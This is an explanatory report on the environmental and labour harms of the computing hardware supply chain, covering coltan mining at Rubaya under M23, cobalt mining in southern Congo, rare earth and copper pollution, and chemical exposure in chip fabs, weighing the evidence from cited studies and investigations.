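# The environmental and labour harms of computing hardware, and the case for counting them in technology ethics

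## What is computing's hardware supply chain, and which harms are at issue?

The hardware supply chain of a phone, laptop or data-centre server runs from mining and refining through chip-making and assembly to disposal. It harms miners, factory workers and people who live near mines, plants and dumps, and it damages rivers and soils. Writers on the ethics of computing disagree about whether these harms should count in judging the technology or belong to the ethics of mining and factory work in general.

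Upstream means towards the mine, and downstream means towards the finished product, its user and its disposal. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call one organisation upstream of another when it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI-related activities. The terms are relative, so a chip factory is downstream of the plant that refines its metals and upstream of the firm that builds servers.

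### One accelerator, from ore to scrap

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations AI needs. The usual kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many calculations at once and was first designed to draw video-game images. NVIDIA, a Californian company, designs most of the expensive ones. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) quotes an estimate that it has 80 to 95 percent of the market for top-end AI chips. As a listed company, NVIDIA must publish some information about its suppliers, so its products are the easiest to trace.

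The supply chain for an accelerator begins with mining. Valdivia (2024), in *The supply chain capitalism of AI*, names silicon and copper as the main materials of a GPU, with tantalum, tungsten, gold, palladium and boron among the others. Copper comes largely from Chile, Peru and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Coltan, the ore that yields tantalum, comes mostly from Congo and Rwanda, and most tungsten comes from China. Large listed companies own some of the mines, while others are artisanal, meaning that people dig on a small scale with hand tools, often informally.

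Traders then carry the ore to a smelter, a plant that mixes ore from many mines and refines it into metal. (Gold plants are usually called refiners, but "smelter" covers both here.) Smelters can be far from the mines. NVIDIA's *Conflict Minerals Report* (2025), a filing under a US rule on minerals from Congo and its neighbours, lists 36 tantalum smelters that may have supplied metal for its products in 2024. Fifteen are in China, five in the United States and four in Japan. Only one is in Africa, in Rwanda.

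Component makers buy the refined metal. Some turn tantalum into capacitors, small parts that store charge and keep a chip's voltage steady. Others make the substrate, the layered board that the chip sits on, or the memory chips that go beside it. These firms are concentrated in East Asia. Unimicron and Kinsus make substrates in Taiwan, and SK Hynix and Samsung make memory in South Korea. Micron, another memory maker, is based in the United States.

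The processor is made in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. NVIDIA owns no fabs and sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan and to Samsung. TSMC prints the most advanced patterns with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Chip-making equipment is also made with mined minerals. Applied Materials, an American maker of this equipment, files a conflict minerals report every year, most recently its *Conflict Minerals Report* (2026).

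After the wafer leaves the fab, other workers do the packaging and testing. They cut up the wafer, join the processor to its memory on the substrate and check that the result works. NVIDIA's *How the World’s Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026), a profile of its head of operations, names SPIL and KYEC, two Taiwanese firms that were already assembling and testing the company's chips more than two decades ago, and Amkor, an American firm with much of its capacity in Asia. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Wistron and Fabrinet then mount the finished parts on boards and the boards in racks. Much of this work is done in Taiwan, China, Thailand and Vietnam, with a growing share in Mexico and the United States. NVIDIA counts more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries for Vera Rubin, its current generation of rack-sized machines, which presumably leaves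 out the mines.

A cloud company such as Microsoft, Google or Oracle buys the racks and runs them in a data centre. Valdivia puts the average life of such electronics at about five years. Muldoon and his co-authors report that the largest cloud companies have extended the working life of their servers from four or five years to six, though this was a change in an accounting estimate, and the servers may be removed earlier or later. The operator then sells the old machines, sends them to a recycler or throws them away. Recyclers recover some of the metal. Valdivia writes that a large volume of discarded electronics ends up in incinerators or landfills, often in poorer countries.

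### Why the brand rarely knows the mine

Many companies share this chain because each stage is expensive and hard to learn. In 2022 TSMC put the cost of its first two fabs in Arizona at about $40 billion, and a firm that spent that much on its own fabs would have to keep them busy. NVIDIA says in its filing that outsourcing lets it avoid many of the costs and risks of owning factories and put its resources into design and marketing.

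A buyer can influence suppliers it does not own. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, reports that Nvidia is committing billions of dollars to suppliers of substrates, optical parts, packaging and testing, which reserves capacity at nearly every stage through 2028. Valdivia calls this arrangement "supply chain capitalism", a phrase from the anthropologist Anna Tsing, because the firms are legally independent but still subject to the chain's discipline. It is less clear how far up the chain that discipline reaches, since the deals Uko describes stop well short of any smelter.

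For 2024, NVIDIA asked 130 direct suppliers which smelters processed the metal in their parts. All of them answered, and together they named up to 246 processing plants, 39 of which took in material from Congo or an adjoining country. But NVIDIA states that it has no direct relationship with any smelter or refiner, that it could not determine the origin of all the minerals in its products, and that the information it receives may be incomplete or fraudulent. The list covers the company's whole catalogue, from games consoles to data-centre GPUs, so it does not show which smelter supplied the metal in a given chip.

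*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) models this kind of blindness mathematically. The paper is about software, but the model also applies to hardware. It represents the chain as a graph, with an arrow from each supplier to each of its customers, and assumes that a participant knows only the suppliers within *m* steps of it. Anything that happens between two suppliers further away is hidden from it. NVIDIA says that it engages its first and second tiers of suppliers, so its *m* is about two. Tantalum could plausibly pass from a mine to a trader, a smelter, a capacitor maker, a board assembler and then NVIDIA, which would put the smelter three steps away and the mine five. The questionnaire is meant to extend NVIDIA's view by having each supplier ask its own suppliers, but the results include any mistakes those suppliers make.

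The trail from mine to device breaks at the smelter. Until then, ore can be kept in separate lots, bagged and tagged with its origin. The smelter processes lots from different mines in the same furnace or chemical bath, and the metal that comes out has no tag or visible sign of its source. Because there are far fewer smelters than mines or electronics brands, the industry uses them as its checkpoint. AMD, NVIDIA's main American rival in AI chips, says it aims to buy only from smelters and refiners that take part in third-party audits.

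Even scholars of the subject can overlook this break. Valdivia's diagram of the chain shows NVIDIA obtaining "tantalum from Kazakhstan", and Muldoon and his co-authors describe the 259 companies in an earlier NVIDIA filing as mining companies. In the 2025 filing, the entries are smelters and refiners. The only Kazakh entry for tantalum is the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, a processing works, so its listing does not establish where the ore came from.

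### What counts as a harm

Harm here means damage that has actually happened to a person, a community or an ecosystem. It includes injury, illness, coercion, pollution, dispossession (the loss of land, water or a livelihood without real consent) and the financing of violence, as when armed groups tax or control a trade in minerals. Tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold are called "conflict minerals" when their trade may pay for fighting. Pollution counts as harm even if nobody has fallen ill yet, because it has already damaged the ecosystem.

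A harm differs from a burden that someone freely accepts. Suppose an engineer at a chip factory works nights for extra pay. She knows the terms, could turn them down without ruin, and has an employer who keeps to them. Night work may be unpleasant, but it would be odd to list it among the harms of computing. A migrant who works the same hours for the same wages, but who borrowed heavily to pay a recruiter and cannot leave until he clears the debt, is in a different position.

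Artisanal mining is harder to classify. A man may sensibly choose to dig because nothing else nearby pays as well. If the shaft collapses and injures him, that still counts as a harm here, because accepting a risk is not the same as agreeing to the accident. His consent matters to the separate question of whether anyone wronged him.

A harm also differs from a risk. A waste dam that might burst poses a risk, which becomes a harm only if the dam bursts. Risks matter morally, but adding them to harms would count some damage twice. They also need different evidence, since records can establish a harm while a risk has to be forecast. The distinction is harder to draw when illness takes years to develop. A worker who breathes in a solvent today may fall ill long after leaving the factory, and until then the developing illness can't be told apart from a risk.

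NVIDIA's sustainability report for its 2026 fiscal year lists common findings from supplier audits, including problems with freely chosen employment, working hours, wages, emergency preparedness and occupational safety. These findings differ in kind. Problems with freely chosen employment suggest coercion, while a missing evacuation plan is a risk. Long hours could be a harm to workers or a burden they accept, depending on whether they can refuse them. The Responsible Business Alliance, the industry body behind the audit standard, pools the findings anonymously in its public report, so the list doesn't show how often each problem occurs or at whose factory.

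These harms fall mostly on miners, smelter and factory workers, recyclers, and residents near the sites, rather than on the people who receive the product. Muldoon and his colleagues cite an estimate that 70 percent of deposits containing nickel, zinc, cobalt or tungsten lie in Indigenous and peasant territories, mostly in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and the Asia–Pacific region. The estimate is of where deposits lie, not of who was harmed, and these metals have many uses besides electronics. Muldoon and his colleagues also cite an estimate that three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity. The people harmed and the people who benefit overlap a little, since miners own phones and supply-chain workers earn wages.

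### Embodied and operational impact

Environmental researchers divide a machine's environmental effects into embodied and operational impacts. Embodied impact is the damage done by making and disposing of the machine. Operational impact is the damage done by running it, mostly through electricity use. The category depends on what is being studied, so the electricity a chip factory uses is part of the factory's operational impact and also part of the embodied impact of the accelerators it makes.

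Published figures often cover less than the full embodied impact. NVIDIA reports that embodied carbon fell by 24 percent between two generations of its accelerator boards. This compares boards doing the same large workloads, so total emissions can still rise if customers buy more of them. The underlying studies are "cradle-to-gate", covering the stages from raw material extraction to final assembly but not disposal. They also measure only greenhouse gases, so they leave out water pollution. Embodied impact is an environmental measure, so injuries and other harms to workers need separate evidence.

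This report does not cover the electricity and water that data centres use, data labelling (the often badly paid work of preparing examples for AI systems to learn from), or the harms of software that sorts, monitors or misinforms people. All of these have large literatures. Some sources are only partly in scope. For example, the report covers Valdivia's account of mines, chips and dumps, but not her fieldwork on data centres and scarce water in the Mexican state of Querétaro.

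### Two meanings of "AI supply chain"

Much of the recent writing on these questions concerns AI, where "AI supply chain" has a wide sense and a narrow one. Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger use the wide sense, in which the chain is the set of processes by which networked organisations turn raw materials into AI systems, with the hardware ending as recycled material or waste. They divide it into four spheres. AI infrastructure covers minerals, chips, software and data centres; AI preparation covers datasets, model development and data work; AI deployment covers the sale and use of the finished system; and e-waste covers discarded electrical and electronic equipment.

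In the narrow sense, the chain consists of software. Hopkins and colleagues draw it as a graph whose nodes are models and datasets, and they leave computing power to future work. The "raw material" in their typical chain is a large dataset. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) similarly covers the chain from the first collection of training data to the final run of the model in use.

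There are good reasons for the narrow definition. If a hospital's transcription tool fails because of a flaw in the underlying language model, finding the fault and deciding who is liable requires a map of models and data. A list of tantalum smelters would not help. The map becomes a problem only when someone treats it as the whole supply chain, because it leaves out mines and the people who work in them.

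Cen and colleagues fall somewhere in between. Their network contains about 9,700 organisations, drawn from over 13,000 public documents, and they describe chip designers and manufacturers as "far upstream". Their own definition would reach further, because a smelter provides inputs that materially enable a chip factory's work, which puts every AI company that uses the chips downstream of the smelter. Mines remain at the edge of the network because of the search method, which began from 36 developers of large AI models and collected news articles, press releases and company blogs. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is densest around those developers.

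The weakness of the wide definition is that it is hard to know where to stop. Data centres need concrete and steel, and steelworks need coal. If every input counts, the AI supply chain includes much of the world economy, and calling a harm one of AI's harms means very little. Muldoon and his co-authors give no cutoff rule. They also mention smelting only in passing and server assembly barely at all. The hardware supply chain corresponds to the mineral and chip parts of their first sphere and all of their fourth. The other two spheres, preparation and deployment, lie mostly outside it.

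## What harms does mining for electronics cause?

The harms of mining vary by metal. Coltan diggers in eastern Congo die in landslides and work under an armed group that taxes the trade. In the south of the country, cobalt mining brings tunnel collapses, dust, child labour and evictions. Rare earth and copper mining does much of its damage through water, often to people who have never worked in a mine. Scientists have measured some of the contamination, including arsenic in rivers and cobalt in children's urine. Most of the evidence on beatings and killings is testimony, because the people who control the pits keep inspectors out.

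### Tantalum at Rubaya

The hills around Rubaya, a town in North Kivu province in eastern Congo, supply about 15 percent of the world's tantalum. Reuters (2026) reports that people dig there by hand for a few dollars a day. The magazine Geeska describes overcrowded tunnels without roof supports. The Rwanda-backed rebel group M23 has controlled the mines since April 2024.

The way miners dig causes landslides. They cut into the foot of a slope, removing support for the ground above, and pile loose earth nearby. Heavy rain soaks into the earth, making it heavier and weaker. Hundreds of people may be in or below the pits when the hillside collapses, and survivors without excavators have to search for the buried by hand.

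On 28 January 2026 a landslide buried several mine workings at Rubaya, in eastern Congo. M23's authorities reported at least 200 deaths, according to Michigan Public's *Mine collapses in eastern Congo, leaving at least 200 dead* (2026). Local civil society groups counted at least 300 dead and about 100 missing, according to Le Soft International's *Plus de 300 morts à Rubaya* (2026). They said that traders, women and children were among the buried and that flooded rivers had carried some bodies away, which helps explain why there is no firm total.

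The mines collapsed again on 3 March. Congo's mining ministry said at least 200 people had died. A senior M23 official said bombs had killed five people and there had been no landslide. A miner told AP (2026) that he had helped recover more than 200 bodies and that the pit owners did not want the exact number known.

M23 had reason to keep the January figure low, so its toll of 200 is a reliable minimum. The March toll is less reliable, because the ministry is at war with M23 and gains from a high number, and only one witness, a miner, supports it. The two collapses killed at least 205 people by M23's figures, and 500 or more by those of civil society and the ministry. The government also says that over 300 people died in similar accidents at the mine in 2025, according to The Northern Miner's *Near 400 feared dead in DRC mine collapse*. M23 replied that the government had ignored many deadly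 accidents in mines the government controls. Hand-dug pits collapse under any authority, though that doesn't excuse M23.

Miners also suffer deliberate harms, such as beatings and forced labour. Amnesty International interviewed 26 people about Rubaya and about Lomera, a gold mine in neighbouring South Kivu. Its findings, reported in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), include the killing of 18 artisanal miners at the two sites. Witnesses and relatives said that ten died from beatings, gunmen shot two, and the other six were found dead after abductions. Sixteen people described torture or other ill-treatment. Miners also said that M23 fighters forced them to dig, often keeping them underground for more than a week at a time.

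*Amnesty alleges killings and torture at M23-controlled mines in eastern DR Congo* (Boechat, 2026) reports on Amnesty's interviews about events between January 2025 and March 2026. Neither M23 nor the Rwandan government answered Amnesty's request for comment. With 26 interviews, Amnesty can make a serious case that the alleged killings happened, but it can't show how common such killings are. Miners at Rubaya separately told Global Witness, a campaign group that investigates the trade in natural resources, that M23 beats people who defy its orders (allAfrica, 2026).

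#### How M23 earns money from the mines

M23 makes money from coltan by controlling and taxing the trade, without having to dig the ore itself. According to UN investigators, whose account Creamer Media (2025) summarises, the rebels set up a mining ministry after the takeover, patrolled the town and the pits, and made sure that miners sold only to traders M23 had authorised. They doubled the diggers' wages to persuade them to stay, and used forced labour to widen the roads for trucks. A Global Witness team later travelled with a smuggler from Rubaya towards Goma, the provincial capital. At checkpoints, he had to prove to M23 fighters that he had paid their "taxes". Much of the coltan then crosses into Rwanda.

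M23 publishes no accounts, so the size of these payments has to be estimated. In September 2024 the head of the UN mission in Congo told the Security Council that Rubaya brought the group about $300,000 a month, as Reuters (2024) reported. The UN Group of Experts on the DRC, which monitors UN sanctions on Congo, gave a higher figure of at least $800,000 a month, or nearly $10 million a year, in its *Letter dated 27 December 2024 from the Group of Experts* (2024). It also estimated that smugglers took more than 120 tonnes of coltan a month from Rubaya to Rwanda, so M23's income works out at roughly $7 per kilogram.

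M23 has since taken more mines. The UN's *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025) found that the group controlled nearly half of South Kivu's output of coltan and cassiterite (tin ore), and over two-thirds of its wolframite (a tungsten ore). So the figure for Rubaya alone probably understates what M23 now earns from minerals.

It is harder to establish what the money pays for. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that M23 and Rwandan forces had rounded up thousands of people, including children as young as 12, and held them in two training camps. Former detainees thought that hundreds, perhaps more, died in those camps in 2025 from beatings, executions and harsh conditions. UN human rights monitors attributed to M23 about 45 percent of the summary executions they recorded across Congo between April and October 2025. The true numbers are probably higher, because M23 has kept the Group of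 Experts out of its territory since January 2025.

Human Rights Watch does not connect the camps to mining revenue. M23 would be dangerous even without Rubaya, because Rwandan troops also support it. Other forces also commit abuses, including militias allied with the Congolese government. The mines are therefore one source of support for the violence, but nobody can say how much of it they cause.

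Research on other mines makes the link between mining and war more plausible. Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in *This Mine Is Mine!*, compared small areas of Africa with and without mines as world mineral prices rose and fell between 1997 and 2010. Fighting increased in mining areas when the price of the local mineral went up. They estimated that rising prices could explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence in the countries they studied. They also found that armed groups fought more in other places after capturing a mine, as one would expect if mines fund wars.

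### Cobalt in southern Congo

Cobalt goes into the lithium-ion batteries of phones and laptops, though electric cars now use a great deal of it too. Kara (2026), in an excerpt from *Cobalt Red*, writes that Katanga, in south-eastern Congo, holds more cobalt than the rest of the planet. The ore usually occurs with copper. Large companies, many of them Chinese, dig most of it from open pits. Artisanal miners dig the rest, sometimes on company land or beneath their own houses.

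Artisanal tunnels can go down thirty metres or more, usually without supports or proper ventilation. Miners die when the walls cave in or the air runs out. In *This Is What We Die For* (2016), Amnesty International and the Congolese organisation Afrewatch counted at least 80 deaths underground in southern Congo between September 2014 and December 2015. They thought the real number was much higher, since many accidents go unrecorded. Crowding is another danger. At least 32 people died in November 2025 when a makeshift bridge collapsed at the Kalando mine in Lualaba province. Congo's artisanal mining agency said that gunfire from soldiers had caused a panic.

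#### Counting the children

The best-known figure for child labour comes from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which estimated in 2014 that about 40,000 boys and girls worked in mines across southern Congo. Many of them worked in cobalt mines, but the estimate covered every kind of mine, and journalists often misreport it as 40,000 children mining cobalt. The estimate is also more than a decade old, and cobalt production has grown a great deal since.

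Faber, Krause and Sánchez de la Sierra (2017) used a more transparent method in *Artisanal Mining, Livelihoods, and Child Labor in the Cobalt Supply Chain of the Democratic Republic of Congo*. They surveyed households in a sample of mining communities in the copper and cobalt belt, asked what work the children did, and scaled the answers up to the whole belt. They estimated that several thousand children worked in mining, far fewer than UNICEF's estimate.

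The survey is better evidence, but it probably misses some children. A household survey can't find a child who lives alone at a mine, and parents may not admit that their children do illegal work. The two estimates also cover different places. It seems safe to say that thousands of children work in and around cobalt mines, but not to give a more precise total.

Such counts also depend on what "working in a mine" means. Amnesty and Afrewatch interviewed 87 current and former cobalt miners, 17 of them children. Most of the children collected, sorted, washed or carried ore at the surface, and some went underground. They typically earned a dollar or two a day, and some carried sacks that weighed more than 20 kilograms. Congolese law bars everyone under 18 from all of this work, so children who wash ore and children who dig in tunnels both count as child miners, although they face different risks.

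#### Dust and evictions

Digging and crushing ore releases dust that contains cobalt and other metals. Miners and their neighbours breathe it in. Banza Lubaba Nkulu, Casas and colleagues (2018), in *Sustainability of artisanal mining of cobalt in DR Congo*, measured this exposure in Kasulo, a district of Kolwezi where residents had found ore under their homes. They tested the blood and urine of people there and in a nearby area without mining. Cobalt levels were much higher in Kasulo, and highest in the children, who also showed more signs of DNA damage. The study included only 72 people, but it measured exposure directly instead of inferring it from where people lived.

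Evidence of disease is more limited. *Metal mining and birth defects* (Van Brusselen, Kayembe-Kitenge and colleagues, 2020) compared 138 newborns with visible birth defects in Lubumbashi, the largest city in the region, with 108 healthy newborns. The odds of a defect were about five and a half times as high if the father had a mining-related job. The margin of error ran from just above one to 25, so the effect could be slight or very large. Metal levels measured in the mothers and babies mostly did not explain the difference. These results justify a larger study but do not establish a harm.

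Industrial mines cause fewer tunnel deaths, but they need land. The city of Kolwezi sits on top of ore, and companies have expanded their mines into parts of the city and its surroundings. For *Powering Change or Business as Usual?* (2023), Amnesty International and a Congolese partner organisation interviewed more than 130 people affected by mining projects there. People described losing homes and farmland with little consultation and too little compensation to replace them. In one settlement, they said, soldiers burned down houses and beat residents. Some of the companies disputed parts of this account. Drivers whose batteries contain metal from supposedly "clean" industrial mines may therefore avoid supporting child labour but still help fund evictions.

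#### The argument over *Cobalt Red*

Siddharth Kara, a writer on modern slavery, brought these conditions to a mass audience with his 2023 book *Cobalt Red*. He travelled through the mining region and centred the book on testimony from miners, injured children and bereaved parents, including accounts of accidents that no company or government had recorded.

In a joint openDemocracy article in 2023, a group of researchers who work on Congolese mining, several of them Congolese, argued that Kara's book revived colonial images of Congo as a place of helpless victims and savagery. They also objected that he had ignored much of the existing research, including work by Congolese scholars, and had questioned traumatised people in ways that raised ethical problems. In their view, he gave too little attention to why people choose to mine and what they would lose if the mines closed.

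These criticisms mostly concern how Kara gathered and framed his evidence. The critics don't deny that children work in the mines or that tunnels collapse, and other investigators have found both. But Kara's encounters are not a representative sample, so they can't show how many miners live as his witnesses do. And readers who conclude that all artisanal mining is slavery will probably want it abolished, though many miners don't.

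### Rare earths in China and Myanmar

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used to make the strong, light magnets in hard disks, speakers, cooling fans and phone vibration motors. The metals are not especially rare, but they are thinly spread, and extracting them takes large amounts of chemicals.

The heavier kinds, such as dysprosium and terbium, come mainly from clays in southern China and northern Myanmar. The metals cling to the surface of the clay as positively charged ions, so miners can wash them off without crushing any rock. The usual method has four steps:

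1. Workers drill holes into a hillside and pump in a solution of ammonium sulphate.
2. Ammonium ions take the place of the rare earth ions on the clay. Three ammonium ions, each with a single positive charge, release one rare earth ion with a charge of three.
3. The liquid, which now carries the rare earths, seeps downhill into collection pools.
4. Workers add ammonium bicarbonate or oxalic acid, which turns the dissolved metals into a solid that they can filter out and roast.

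Some of the liquid misses the pools and carries ammonium and sulphate into groundwater and streams. It makes the soil more acidic, which releases other metals that the clay had held, such as lead and cadmium. The hillside can also slide because it is full of water. Miners used to strip off the forest and soil and soak the clay in heaps. The newer method leaves more trees standing, but much of its damage is hard to see.

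Rare earth mining has caused damage in China for decades. In 2012 a deputy industry minister, Su Bo, put the cost of cleaning up the mines around Ganzhou, in Jiangxi province, at 38 billion yuan, then about $6 billion. That was several times the industry's annual profit in the province. The lighter rare earths come mostly from hard rock at Bayan Obo in northern China, and mining them causes a different problem. The ore also contains thorium, a radioactive metal, and much of the thorium has ended up in a waste pond near the city of Baotou.

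As China tightened its rules, mining moved over the border to Kachin State in Myanmar, and Chinese buyers and chemicals followed. Using satellite images, Global Witness counted about 2,700 collection pools at almost 300 sites in *Myanmar's Poisoned Mountains* (2022), up from a handful in 2016. Residents reported dead fish and undrinkable streams. The count is solid, but it shows the scale of mining, not how much pollution reached people. Armed groups profit here too. The Kachin Independence Army, which is fighting Myanmar's military government, captured the main mining district in late 2024 and has taxed the trade since.

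Some of the firmest measurements come from Thailand, where officials can take samples. In spring 2025 Thailand's Pollution Control Department found 0.026 milligrams of arsenic per litre near the border in the Kok River, which flows in from Myanmar's Shan State. That is more than twice the Thai limit of 0.01. Officials warned people to stay out of the water, and fishers and tour operators lost customers. Later tests also found arsenic above the limit in parts of the Mekong and in the Sai River, another of its tributaries from Myanmar.

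The arsenic has been measured, but its source has only been inferred. Levels were highest near the border, which suggests the arsenic came from upstream, and satellite images show new rare earth mines on the Myanmar side of the Kok basin. But there are also gold mines there, and gold mining often releases arsenic. Thai scientists can't sample the streams immediately below each mine because the United Wa State Army, another armed group, controls much of the area. Until someone can, nobody can tell how much of the arsenic came from rare earth mining, how much from gold mining, and how much the 2024 floods washed out of natural rock.

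### Copper and tin

Copper carries current in chips, boards and power cables. Its ores now typically contain well under one percent metal, so a mine must dig up more than a hundred tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper. The mine grinds the ore to a powder, floats off the copper minerals and pumps the remaining slurry, called tailings, into a pond behind a dam that must hold long after the mine has closed.

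Tailings and waste rock often contain pyrite, a compound of iron and sulphur. Buried pyrite is harmless, but mining exposes it to air and water, and it turns to acid:

4FeS₂ + 15O₂ + 14H₂O → 4Fe(OH)₃ + 8H₂SO₄

When mining exposes iron sulphide minerals such as pyrite to air and water, they react to form sulphuric acid and rust-coloured iron hydroxide, which coats stream beds. The acid dissolves copper, cadmium and other metals from the surrounding rock and carries them downstream. Bacteria speed up the reaction, which can continue for centuries. Mining engineers call this acid drainage and can slow it by keeping the waste under water or a layer of clay, but somebody has to maintain the cover.

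Mining can cause sudden harm when a tailings dam, which holds mine waste, fails. On 18 February 2025 one broke at a copper mine in Chambishi, Zambia, owned by Sino-Metals Leach, a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company. By the first estimate, about 50 million litres of acidic waste ran into a stream that feeds the Kafue River, on which more than half of Zambia's people depend. Fish died about 100 kilometres downstream, and the authorities shut off the water supply to Kitwe, a city of some 700,000 people. Drizit, a South African firm that Sino-Metals had hired to assess the spill, later put it at 1.5 million tonnes, some thirty times the first estimate. Sino-Metals ended the firm's contract and disputed its findings. Both companies agree that the dam broke and polluted the river, but they disagree about how much waste is still in the ground.

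Tin is used in the solder that joins almost every component to its circuit board. Mining it does damage mostly by clearing land, since its main ore is an oxide and doesn't produce acid as pyrite does. On the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung, miners strip away forest and topsoil to reach tin-bearing sand, leaving flooded pits and soil too poor for most crops. Offshore, dredges suck up the seabed and stir up mud that smothers coral and drives away fish. Farmers and fishers lose their livelihoods, though some take up mining.

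The broadest counts of harm across the industry are counts of allegations. Reuters' *Clean energy, dirty mining* (2026) reports that the Business and Human Rights Centre, a London non-profit, recorded 329 allegations of abuse connected with minerals for clean energy in 2025, 73 percent more than in 2024. Several of these minerals are also used in computers. The increase could mean more abuse, more mining or more people looking for abuse, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much harm grew.

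### Does mining do net good where it takes place?

Defenders of mining often argue that miners must be better off because mining pays better than any other work nearby. This argument has considerable merit. Amnesty estimates that tens of thousands of people rely on the mines that M23 holds in North and South Kivu. Survivors of the January landslide went back to work at Rubaya, and M23 blamed poverty for driving miners into danger.

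Von der Goltz and Barnwal (2019), in *Mines*, combined household surveys from 44 developing countries with the locations and opening dates of mines. They compared families who lived very close to a mine with families a little further away, which removes many of the differences between regions. The closer families' wealth, measured by possessions such as a radio or a solid floor, rose by about 0.3 of a standard deviation, a large effect for one local industry.

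They also found damage to health near mines where they expected contamination with lead and other heavy metals. Anaemia was about ten percentage points more common among women there, and stunted growth was about five points more common among children. A community could therefore become wealthier on average while its health got worse, and the gain in wealth doesn't cancel the harm to children whose growth is stunted.

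The effect of mining on local incomes also depends on the kind of mine. In *The Gold Digger and the Machine*, Bazillier and Girard (2020) found that when the world gold price rose by 10 percent, households near artisanal mines in Burkina Faso increased their consumption by a little over 1 percent. The opening of an industrial mine had no measurable effect on consumption nearby. Artisanal mining employs many people and pays them in cash, while an industrial mine employs few and sends most of its income elsewhere. This counts against the common assumption that industrial mines are always better for local people because they are safer. The findings may not apply to coltan, since gold is easier to sell and the sites in Burkina Faso were not controlled by a group like M23.

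Neither study can settle whether mining at Rubaya does net good. A miner who chooses to dig prefers the pit to his other options, but those may be poor because of the war. The UN Group of Experts found that M23 had barred civilians in parts of North Kivu from their own land, which led to loss of livelihoods and famine. A farmer who turns to mining after losing his fields earns more than he otherwise would, but it would be strange to credit the armed group with the difference. The doubled wages at Rubaya are just as hard to interpret, because the rebels raised pay to keep diggers at work and also forced some of them to dig.

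*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a literature review, concluded that environmental damage falls mainly on marginalised communities while a few wealthy actors collect most of the benefits. The review did not measure miners' incomes, and the studies of local wealth suggest that it leaves out a real gain. But a fisher on the Kok River gets no wage from the mines upstream, and neither does a family in Kitwe without water. The claim that mining does net good is strongest for artisanal miners who can leave, and it hardly applies to people who only live downstream.

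## What harms do chip-making and assembly cause?

The main danger in a chip factory, or fab, is chemical exposure. Workers have breathed solvents and handled acids, and some of these chemicals leave the plant in its exhaust and wastewater. Women who operated machines in older South Korean fabs died of blood cancers more often than other women of their age, and women who worked in fabs in the 1980s miscarried more often than colleagues in other jobs. Nobody has shown which substance was responsible. The worst harms in assembly plants come from the terms of employment, including excessive hours, debts to recruiters and, according to some investigators, coercion by the Chinese state.

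### How a wafer is processed

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 30 centimetres across. It repeats a few basic operations hundreds of times over two or three months. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, warns that the industry uses hundreds of chemicals, many of them in large amounts.

Deposition adds a thin film. In the commonest method, gases such as silane react in a hot chamber and leave a solid layer on the wafer. They also coat the chamber walls, so the machine cleans itself with nitrogen trifluoride, which turns the coating into gas:

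3SiO₂ + 4NF₃ → 3SiF₄ + 2N₂ + 3O₂

Pumps draw off the exhaust, including any unreacted cleaning gas, and pass it through scrubbers. *Physicochemical Characteristics and Occupational Exposure of Silica Particles as Byproducts* describes the floor beneath the fab, where this equipment stands and fine silica dust forms as a by-product.

In lithography, the step that prints the pattern, a machine spreads a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist over the wafer, bakes it, and shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask. Photoresist is a mixture of resins, solvents and a compound that releases a strong acid when light hits it. When the wafer is baked again, the acid makes the exposed resin soluble, and a developer washes it away. Many of these acid-releasing compounds are PFAS, a family of thousands of fluorine-based substances often called "forever chemicals" because they barely break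 down in nature. The fluorine makes the acid strong enough to work in tiny amounts.

Etching removes the film wherever the resist has gone. Most of it now takes place in a plasma of fluorinated gas, which turns the solid film into vapour:

SiO₂ + CF₄ → SiF₄ + CO₂

Some etching still uses liquid acids, such as hydrofluoric acid. Doping then adds atoms of arsenic, phosphorus or boron to chosen areas of the wafer to change how well they conduct electricity. The source gases, arsine, phosphine and diborane, are highly poisonous, and the machines that fire the atoms into the wafer also produce X-rays.

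Between these steps the fab cleans the wafer with acids, solvents and ultrapure water, and polishes it flat with a gritty slurry. Polishing takes about 40 percent of the ultrapure water, according to *Semiconductor manufacturing wastewater challenges and the potential solutions via printed electronics*, and leaves almost as much wastewater. This wastewater carries tiny particles of silica, alumina or ceria. Copper, tungsten and other metals form the wiring between layers.

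Modern chip-making machines are sealed, so an operator in a new fab should breathe very little of the fumes on a normal day. The head-to-toe suits that workers wear keep dust off the wafer and do not protect against fumes. The danger comes when somebody opens a machine to repair it or when a pipe fails, and the cause of the resulting injuries is then clear without statistics. In January 2013 hydrofluoric acid leaked at Samsung's plant in Hwaseong, killing a maintenance worker employed by a contractor and injuring four others.

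Older fabs were much more open. In the 1980s, workers in Korean plants handled wafers about 10 centimetres across, largely by hand. The plants automated in stages as wafers got larger, so the women who fell ill in the 2000s had often worked in conditions that no longer exist.

### Secret ingredients

For *Chemical Use and Associated Health Concerns in the Semiconductor Manufacturing Industry* (2020), Yoon, Kim and colleagues asked the twelve main chip workplaces in South Korea to list every chemical product they used. Eleven replied with data for 2015. On average, 33 percent of the products at a workplace contained at least one ingredient that the supplier kept as a trade secret.

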